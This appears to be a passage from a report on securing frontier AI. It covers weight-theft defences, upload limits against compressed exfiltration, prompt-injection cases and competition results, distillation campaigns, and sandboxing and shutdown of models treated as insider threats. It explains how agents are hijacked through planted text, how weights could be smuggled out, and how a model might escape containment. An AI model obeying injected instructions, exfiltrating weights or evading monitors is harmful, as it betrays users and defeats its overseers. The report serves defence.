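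*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to work out the top level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years to spend and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did former officials of Google and the NSA, though a contribution doesn't imply endorsement. The draft is a voluntary standard, written as additions to SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that Sherman recommends for data. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to operate at that level now. The draft therefore starts with whatever takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes.

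Under this design, the developer works on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that hold only the model weights and the software that needs access to them. Staff and AI agents work outside the enclaves and send requests to them. The design is mainly intended for companies whose models do much of their AI research, so that the models' value lies in internal work. Because nothing on the network is open to the public, SL5 as drafted would protect a secret research model but not a chatbot with millions of users.

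### Fewer copies and fewer people

The first control is to keep a model's weights in a few known places and track every copy, because a spare copy on a poorly protected machine undoes the protection of the original. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

The next control is to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. Most employees need to query a model or train a variant of it, and software can let them do both without reading the weights directly. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have direct access. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface makes this dispute less important, since people who can use the weights only through the interface have little opportunity to copy them. Thiergart and colleagues set stricter rules for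 the enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively.

Two-person approval prevents any one employee from exporting or changing the weights alone. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither part works without the other. This stops a single corrupt employee or someone with one stolen account, but not two corrupt employees working together. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make such collusion harder. The control also fails if the second person approves everything out of habit. Anthropic already requires two-party authorisation for access to its weights.

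Vetting is meant to keep out corrupt employees. The SL5 draft has five tiers, from basic checks to verified interviews with the candidate and their references. Only people in the top tier could enter the secure rooms unescorted, and then only in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and doubt that it is enough. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or "new statutory authority". Companies cannot overcome this limit through more effort, because they lack a government's powers to investigate people.

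Vetting also doesn't protect against a model that tries to steal itself. The draft counts misaligned models as a form of insider threat and notes that most defences against states would also help against them, but it leaves controls specific to such models for a later version.

### Encrypting weights while a model runs

Confidential computing protects model weights in use by decrypting them only inside an area of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware provides signed evidence of the software and settings it is running, a process called attestation. The owner of the weights releases the decryption key only if this evidence matches what the owner approved.

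RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting model weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later it was still incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of their isolation, and that chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Existing products also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Developers can't fix these gaps quickly because chipmakers take years to build new security features.

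Companies are already trying to use the technology for models that leave the developer's premises. Some customers want a frontier model on machines they control, for instance in a cloud kept within their own country. Once the weights are there, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is meant to supply one. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains the procedure:

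1. The customer's protected software asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. The hardware returns signed evidence that ties the challenge to the software now running and to a key for the reply.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this software can open.

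The developer can withdraw access if conditions change. If the hardware proves reliable, this control would do some of what companies now rely on contracts to do.

The public demonstration doesn't show that the hardware protections work. It runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests cover the logic of the procedure but not the cryptographic checks on AI chips. OPAQUE's report that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers is better evidence, but it comes from the vendor. An attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can also forge evidence that looks genuine however carefully it is checked. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and the risk is greater here because the customer has the chip in its own building. Withdrawing access doesn't help once the customer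 has a decrypted copy.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The controls described so far try to keep attackers away from the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* assumes that those controls have failed and an attacker fully controls the servers. Because weights are enormous compared with the text a model sends out, a simple device on the outgoing cable could limit total traffic so tightly that sending out the weights would take weeks, while normal answers still got through.

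The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), occupy 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, or about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

The delay matters because defenders might notice. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use a simple formula for this. If defenders have the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, and the copying takes T days, then

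chance of success = (1 − p)^T

If the chance of detection is 5% a day, a thief who has spent years getting in has only about a 30% chance of completing a 23-day theft.

A thief can compress the model before copying it. Developers already compress models by a factor of two to four, but a thief can go further because the stolen files don't have to run efficiently in compressed form. Brown and colleagues accepted heavier damage to the weights and repaired it afterwards with extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. They estimate that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss. In the example above, compressing 2 terabytes by 16 times leaves 125 gigabytes, which takes about 35 hours to copy at 1 megabyte a second and raises the thief's chance of success to about 93%. At 100 times, the copying takes less than six hours. The researchers tested the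 repaired models' abilities only on small models, so the factor for a frontier model is uncertain, but a developer shouldn't set a limit on the assumption that the thief must send the full 2 terabytes.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* explains that the limit is hard to tighten because it can't be lower than the traffic customers need. In the paper's simplest case, each customer receives ten pages of text a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so ten million customers need roughly 300 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used all of that capacity could take the full 2 terabytes in a week. Serving images, speech and video would require a much higher limit.

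Developers can also compress their models' answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then encoded them using a language model, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. In the example, customers would then need only 9 gigabytes a day, and if the limit were set at that level, sending 125 gigabytes would take two weeks and sending 20 gigabytes a little over two days. The two kinds of compression therefore roughly cancel out.

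The same paper also tests a more extreme method. A small model on the customer's side drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model answers them, so only ten bits have to leave the data centre. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger model could solve, this fixed between 23% and 72% on the easier tests and between 7% and 38% on the harder ones. In a control experiment, the small model answered its own questions. It fixed 19% on grade-school mathematics, against 23% with the large model's help, and did slightly better alone on a hard mathematics competition. Much of the gain seems to come from letting the small model reason for longer.

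RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and hardly a burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. Later work suggests that both sides were partly right, since limits are promising for a research model that sends out little but much weaker for a popular service. Anthropic has put preliminary limits in place. In the SL5 draft, hardware enforces the limits at the edge of each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross that edge.

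A limit on outgoing network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, or a rival from training its own model on the original model's answers (distillation). It also doesn't restrict incoming data, and an attacker who can't steal a model may still be able to sabotage it. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes extending RAND's security levels to cover tampering as well as theft, through voluntary standards that NIST would write with CAISI.

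### The price of strong security

These controls slow people down. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage reports that employees get annoyed when a company asks them to use a work phone or two-factor authentication for everything. Keeping weights from most staff limits how many can contribute, and dividing up information leaves fewer people looking at each problem. In his view, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company acting alone therefore could not sustain a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival.

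Some methods that governments use would be even more damaging. Thiergart notes that frontier developers depend on many foreign engineers in positions they can't easily fill with US citizens. She thinks US security clearances take too long for the industry, and that the strict separation of information used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. The SL5 design would also greatly hinder training, because enclaves in different buildings can't share a network connection and any data above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A company that trains one model across several data centres might have to stop doing so or find a very different method.

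These controls would also hinder safety research. Much of this research involves experiments on the newest model, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the weights. Under the SL5 draft, this work would take place inside an enclave, where researchers can run only code that has already passed testing and been signed. Weaker security is not necessarily better for safety, however, because someone who steals a model can remove whatever safeguards the research produces.

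*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, mainly to stop criminals from stealing and publishing them, and that real assurance of safety would require SL5. Yet because of the costs, it advises even a safety-focused company not to adopt SL5 on its own. This advice makes sense for one company but leaves the industry as a whole less secure than its models may require.

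### Can the defence hold?

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that AI companies can't keep out capable states, or could do so only by ruining their own research. He concedes that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and that even the US government lost millions of security-clearance applications to Chinese hackers. He also gives up on protecting most research ideas, because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two.

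He is more hopeful about weights because they are very large and almost nobody needs direct access to them, two of the reasons RAND gives. He wants a data centre that works like a deep vault, with narrow, well-understood channels for requests and answers. He aims to make stealing a model cost more than building one, which is more modest than making theft impossible.

Brundage's evidence that such security can work comes from other fields. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of terrorists' hands while keeping them ready for use. Companies protect the private keys that secure internet connections depend on, though a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars. Neither comparison is very close. A nuclear weapon stays in storage, as he admits, and a private key is small enough to fit inside one tamper-resistant device, but a popular model has to run on thousands of chips at once and constantly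 respond to requests from the public. The comparisons are closer for a model that a company uses only internally.

Another reply is that weights may not be the right thing to protect, because a rival can use distillation or stolen research ideas to build a similar model. Brundage answers that distilled copies tend to perform worse than the original and that a rival with good ideas still needs computing power to turn them into good weights. This answer is persuasive while leading developers have much more computing power than those stealing from them, but less so if that gap closes.

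Thiergart believes that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but values strong containment because it buys time. On balance, Brundage has a good case that companies could make weights much harder to steal at a tolerable cost. Whether they could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state is unproven, since no AI company has yet built the system this would require.

### Who would pay for it

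Brundage proposes that governments share the cost by funding research on confidential computing and on secure designs that any company can copy. Nevo proposes a much larger effort, a two-to-three-year national sprint covering software, hardware, people, buildings and counterintelligence. The NSA and other agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses before foreign states do. The government would also own a highly secure AI data centre, costing tens of billions of dollars, and run it in partnership with industry.

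Nevo argues for public money on the grounds that the market won't supply enough security. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in wartime, the company's profits don't fall in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also lose ground to competitors that don't. The sprint would answer companies' first objection, that the tools don't exist or cost too much. Nevo stresses that having the option of SL5 doesn't by itself slow anyone down, and leaves open whether its eventual adoption should be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory.

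The pressure that keeps companies from building strong security would also keep them from switching it on. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that companies can't be expected to defend themselves against a state, a conclusion Nevo stops short of. It calls for government-audited data centres and federal vetting for the riskiest models, with low-risk ones left unregulated. Its comparison with nuclear sites assumes that future models will be about as dangerous, which many people dispute. But Arnold's argument is stronger on the narrower question of state espionage, and even Nevo's sprint might need changes to employment law before companies could screen their staff properly.

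## Controls for connection points

A developer that protects its weights from theft still has to let people use the model, and attackers can exploit every form of access. The most obvious connection point is the API that takes customers' requests, but most systems have several others, each of which requires trusting someone.

| Connection point | What crosses it | Whom the system trusts |
|---|---|---|
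| Public API | Requests from customers' programs, and the model's answers | Anyone who holds a valid key |
| Software development kit (SDK) | Ready-made code that customers install to use the API | The kit's publisher and the site that distributes it |
| Plug-in | Data passing between an application and an outside service added to it | The plug-in's maker |
| Document retrieval | Passages that software looks up and adds to the model's input | Everyone who can add to or edit the collection |
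| An agent's tools | Commands to email, browsers, files and other programs, and the results | The tool's operator and whoever wrote the material it returns |

Security teams are already familiar with APIs and SDKs. An SDK is ordinary software, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends getting software packages only from secure repositories that vet them. Sherman would apply the supplier checks he recommends for datasets to APIs and SDKs too.

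Retrieval and tools are harder to secure because outside text goes straight into the model's input. If hundreds of employees can edit the documents that an office chatbot looks up, any of them can influence its answers.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A shared standard cuts the number of connectors needed to link ten applications to twenty tools from as many as 200 to 30, because each application and each tool needs only one. The tool's operator runs a program called an MCP server, which sends the application a plain-language list of what the tool can do. The model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and fills in the details of the request, and the server returns the result.

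A tool's description and its results both enter the model's input, so a dishonest operator can put instructions in either. The danger grows when one agent uses several servers. If a user connects a calendar from a reputable company and a free tool from a stranger, text from the stranger's tool might get the model to misuse the calendar. MCP sets the format of the exchange and provides a way to log in, but it can't verify that a tool's operator is honest. The specification recommends letting users refuse tool calls, but the application's developer decides whether to give them that choice.

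### Conventional controls, from login to log

A customer's program identifies itself to an API with a key, a long secret string, and the service accepts any program that presents it. Keys leak easily, for example when a programmer publishes code that still contains one. RAND recommends encrypting keys and keeping them in a secret manager, software that supplies keys to approved programs when needed. It also recommends multifactor authentication for anyone with access to data in the cloud, and encryption for data travelling between models, APIs and applications. A company can limit the damage from a leak by restricting what each key can do and making it expire soon. But a valid credential doesn't prove that the right person is using it, as the misuse of a contractor's access to Mythos Preview showed.

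Customer checks try to establish who controls an API key. A service might ask for proof of identity or a business registration, and look for payment details that many accounts share. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. Such checks slow down honest customers, and a reseller can pass them and then give access to people who were never checked.

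Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can make in a given period. They stop a faulty program from running up a huge bill, and they slow down anyone guessing passwords or trying out attacks. But a limit usually applies to one account, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times the allowance.

Software can then check the request and the model's answer. RAND recommends a firewall that scans both in full for attack signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks. If another program will act on the answer, that program should check it as carefully as it would check input from an unknown user. For instance, if a shop's chatbot can request refunds, the payment program should still refuse any refund larger than the original price.

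The service also logs what happened. RAND advises backing up the logs to storage that nobody can alter, in case an intruder tries to erase the evidence. The logs may contain customers' private text, so they also need protection from theft.

These controls are mature, and a company has little excuse for lacking them. But they do nothing to stop an authorised user who wants something harmful, and very little to stop a harmful instruction that reaches the model inside an honest user's request.

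### Why prompt injection differs from older flaws

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may never access the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

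Programmers often assume this is a new version of SQL injection, a flaw that websites have had for nearly thirty years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A poorly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type part of a command and get the database to return its contents. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

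Language models have no equivalent fix. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next one. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to favour their instructions, but the model may still follow instructions in the CV. David C thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf.

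SQL injection is also a discouraging precedent for relying on best practice. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. The fix was simple, but it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to prompt the better defaults that have made the flaw rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

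### An email agent, one permission at a time

Suppose an agent can read a user's mailbox, browse the web and send messages. Each morning it summarises new mail and answers routine messages. An email from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to find the user's bank statements and forward them, and the agent follows it. Removing the agent's permissions one at a time shows which harm each one allows.

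- If the agent can save drafts but not send them, it can't forward the statements or email the user's colleagues with a fake request for money. The user has to press "send" and might notice the strange address.
- The statements could still leak through the browser, because opening a web page sends an address to the site, and the address can contain text. Restricting the agent to a few approved sites closes most of this route and also keeps it away from instructions planted elsewhere on the web.
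- If the agent can open only the messages that arrived that morning, it can't find old bank statements, so they are safe even if someone has forgotten to close another way out.
- If the agent can't delete messages or mark them as read, it can't hide a genuine warning from the bank.

Even with these controls, the stranger's email can make the agent write a misleading summary, because writing summaries is its job. The user can guard against that only by checking the inbox.

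David C relays a rule for deciding which permissions to remove, taken from an online discussion between two programmers: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the user's mailbox or write to colleagues in the user's name, because the stranger can't do those things. The rule applies least privilege to whoever wrote the text as well as to whoever runs the agent.

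### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan measured the problem in a public competition run with leading AI companies and the UK and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each competitor controlled one piece of material that the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In most scenarios, the competitor had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one, an agent was looking for urgent emails, and the competitor had to write a fake marketing message that made it mark a notice of a critical deadline as read and leave the notice out of its summary.

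Competitors succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant overall.

The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, since competitors could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger. The models also date from 2025, and most ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode, so the rates may not apply to current products. But many of the 272,000 attempts were experiments. Competitors submitted only 67,634 for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded. An attacker who can practise on a private account before sending the real email would probably do better than 3.2%.

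Even a low failure rate is a problem when attempts cost almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At the best model's 0.5%, the chance is 39% in 100 attempts and more than 99% in 1,000. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000, which is fifty times lower than the best in the competition.

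Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one wording will probably resist a similar one, which helps the defender, but attackers also learn from their failures. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so competitors weren't running out of ideas that worked. The defender's best hope is to notice the failed attempts. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and a series of failed tool calls may reveal it early. This works for repeated attempts on one company, but much less well when an attacker sends one email to each of a thousand companies that don't share information about attacks.

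### Filters compared with limits on action

Filters are meant to recognise malicious text before the model acts on it. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He prefers marking outside text as data, which Microsoft found makes injection harder, but he warns buyers against any product whose maker claims that it stops prompt injection. His warning is well founded. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% by adapting to them. Results from a fixed set of old attacks are therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform against an attacker who knows about it.

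Developers can instead limit what the agent can do, using ordinary software that works the same way whatever text the model has read. David C credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major designs of this kind, published in 2025. In their design, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the outside material but has no tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go. An instruction in a stranger's email might corrupt what the second model reports, but it can't add a step to the plan.

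This is much stronger protection than a filter, but it makes the agent less useful because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a colleague emails to ask for a later meeting, the user may want the agent to move the meeting and tell everyone else, but a strict design would treat the request as data and not act on it. A developer can allow exceptions one by one, but attackers can try to exploit each exception.

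Limits on action also can't prevent a harm that needs the same permissions as the agent's task. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were close to the task. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and an attacker gets it to insert a backdoor. Both the fix and the backdoor require permission to edit the code. Someone could review every change, but the record of an agent's actions is often too long for a person to check properly, and the agent's closing message may not reveal the harmful action. Filters and better training are still useful in these cases, as long as nobody relies on them to stop actions that limits on permissions could block.

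David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high. This advice is sensible but voluntary, and a company whose competitors already sell such an agent has a reason not to follow it. Permissions are useful to an auditor or a legislator because an outsider can check them. A list of what an agent may do stays accurate until someone changes it, while a new attack can immediately make a measured success rate out of date.

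### Distillation through the API

A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking into anything, by asking it a large number of questions through its API and training its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation isn't illegal, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing ones. Anthropic also argues that such copying is dangerous, because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

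On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, officially accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It described distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' development work and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

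Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 came out at the start of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. This doesn't refute the general accusation, which Anthropic had already supported with its own records in February.

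According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests by several routes, including the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and resellers that strip out information about the user. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Others used "transfer stations", grey-market services that relay requests so they don't appear to come from China. If a US company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

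### What rate limits and account checks can achieve

Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

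A useful dataset can be much smaller than 16 million exchanges. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the usual size for the stage where distillation matters most at around a million prompts. Spread over 20,000 accounts, that is 50 prompts each, and no company could set a limit that low without losing its ordinary customers. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Rate limits can therefore make large campaigns slower and more expensive, but they can't stop someone from collecting a small, carefully chosen dataset.

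Looking for patterns across accounts works better. Anthropic found groups of accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more usage than one person could need.

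The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the answers could have shallower reasoning or a different style, and that the company wouldn't tell the account holder, who could otherwise work around the change. The agencies would have companies tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. But a large business or someone running a benchmark can look very much like a distiller, and The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers with no way of knowing. Because that customer can't object, the law may need to restrain this security control.

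Because each provider sees only part of a campaign, the agencies want model companies, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise wider sharing among competitors or what legal protection the participants would need. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes a compliance professional who says US companies have chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Although companies have strong commercial reasons to protect themselves, they can't do it well without help from governments.

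### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Independent writers on AI mostly side with the second view. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's answers are an efficient way to start off another model's reasoning, but doesn't think that losing them would massively hamper Chinese companies. Lambert, who gives the most detailed argument, says that distillation helps mainly at an early stage of post-training, when the new model learns to imitate worked answers. Developers then put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which it tries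 tasks and is rewarded for success, and this stage accounts for a growing share of the final performance. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a developer might do just as well with an openly available one. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks that Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect.

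The best test of these controls is what happens when access gets harder, and there is now some evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One unnamed person with knowledge of the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were increasingly effective, which suggests that the controls have some effect. But new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips took effect on 19 November and could delay the model further, which would make the two causes hard to separate. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

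Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large technology firms with plenty of their own data. Michael Kratsios at the White House expects better detection to have a larger effect. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time. The delay at Z.AI fits either prediction. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development needs stronger evidence than the agencies have published, since the number of tokens a company extracted doesn't show how much they improved its models.

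## Controls for compute

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, needs its own protection because every control described so far runs on it. An intruder who takes over the machines can switch off the filters, erase the logs and, unless special hardware prevents it, read the weights from memory.

Compute is also easier for outsiders to check than data or model weights. Anyone can hide a dataset or a set of weights on a few disks, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies design and which fill large buildings. A government that wants to know who is building powerful models can count chips and ask who rents them.

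Owners of the machines have a reason to pay for protection because it defends them against intruders. Checks are meant to protect everyone else from the owners or their customers, some of whom would rather avoid being checked.

### Protecting the data centre

RAND has one baseline list of controls for cloud systems, which a company rents, and another for on-premises systems, which it runs itself. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers such controls as practical steps for reducing risk, not as a replacement for compliance frameworks or legal advice.

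Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs instead of individuals. A company might create the role of training engineer, allow it to start and change training runs, and give it to twelve people. An engineer who moves to sales loses all of those permissions at once. RAND wants the ability to start or modify training to be restricted by role, since a person with that ability could plant a backdoor without ever accessing the finished weights. The usual weakness is that administrators add permissions to a role whenever somebody complains and rarely remove any.

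Network segmentation divides a company's machines into zones and controls the traffic between them. If someone in the personnel department opens a malicious attachment on a laptop, the attacker gets into the laptop's zone but still has to get through a firewall to reach the training machines. RAND also suggests systems that recognise suspicious traffic and raise an alarm or block it. Segmentation is less useful inside a training cluster, because the chips have to exchange data constantly at very high speed. Companies therefore tend to put the barrier around the cluster, so an intruder who gets past it faces few further barriers inside.

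Hardening a machine means removing the programs, accounts and open connections it doesn't need, replacing default passwords and installing security fixes promptly. This is routine for a payroll server, which does the same job every month. Training systems are harder to keep hardened because researchers are always installing new software. RAND also recommends continuous monitoring, which can catch configuration mistakes as well as intruders.

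The on-premises list also covers the building, with guards, cameras, badges and biometric checks such as fingerprint readers. RAND recommends requiring a second proof of identity at the doors to critical areas, because a thief can clone a badge. It also recommends keeping entry records for 90 days. That is ample for investigating a burglary but may be too short for espionage, which victims often discover much later. The cloud list contains none of these measures, presumably because the provider owns the building. Cloud customers have to trust the provider's physical security or an auditor's report on it.

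Storage drives keep their contents without power, so a discarded drive may still hold model weights or customers' data. RAND recommends storing old hardware securely, recording everyone who has held each item (its chain of custody), and destroying it. Someone should also check the serial numbers of destroyed drives against the inventory, because a dishonest contractor could certify a drive as destroyed and then sell it.

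A company can buy all of this today without waiting for legislation, but it isn't enough against the most capable states, so Nevo wants a government-owned secure data centre. He proposes starting with small prototypes that run finished models but don't do the main training of new ones. He also wants the Commerce Department to map the AI hardware supply chain, including shipping routes, because someone could tamper with equipment before it arrives. The US government already has some technology that would help but has been reluctant to share its anti-tamper methods with industry.

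### Isolated test environments

Most of these controls are designed to keep out outside attackers. A company testing a new model also has to consider that the model itself may be an insider threat. Thiergart warns that it may act with more autonomy than security teams have had to deal with before.

To test how well a new model can break into computers, a developer might set up dummy machines as targets, turn off the model's usual refusals and tell it to attack. If the test goes wrong, the developer has given an attacker a base inside its own company.

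The network around such a test should be default-deny, meaning that it blocks every connection no rule explicitly allows, including the outgoing connections an ordinary office network would let through. Most problems come from the exceptions. The model may need to install software for its task, and opening a route to the internet is the easiest way to provide it, but copying the software onto a server inside the environment beforehand is safer. If the test really needs a live connection, the traffic can go through a relay that permits only a few addresses, though the model can then look for flaws to exploit in the relay. Designers also have to account for minor services such as DNS, which looks up web addresses, because a lookup request can carry data out.

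Credentials inside the environment should work nowhere else. Otherwise, a key forgotten in a settings file could let the model into the developer's cloud account without any clever hacking. Testers can also plant decoy passwords that raise an alarm when someone tries them.

Monitoring has to be live, because reading a log afterwards can't stop a break-in. Agents act too quickly for a person to follow every step, so a program should watch the traffic and pause the test if something looks wrong. Problems are harder to spot in a hacking test, because the testers have asked the model to attack and an attack alone is no reason for alarm. The target is a better signal, so the program should stop the test if the model tries to reach any machine outside the exercise. The monitoring program and its records should also be on separate machines, where the model can't alter them.

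Finally, the developer needs a way to shut the model down from outside, for instance by cutting the network connection and the power, without relying on software the model may have changed. Staff should rehearse the shutdown to learn how long it takes, whether the person on duty at night has the authority to order it, and whether the model could have left scheduled jobs or copies of itself running elsewhere.

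The strength of a sandbox depends on its technology. A container, the kind that uses the fewest computing resources, shares the core of its operating system with other programs on the machine, so one flaw in that core can let a model escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes escape harder. Separate physical machines with no cable to the outside are stronger still. A model that is good at finding unknown software flaws might find one in any software barrier, which is a reason to use several.

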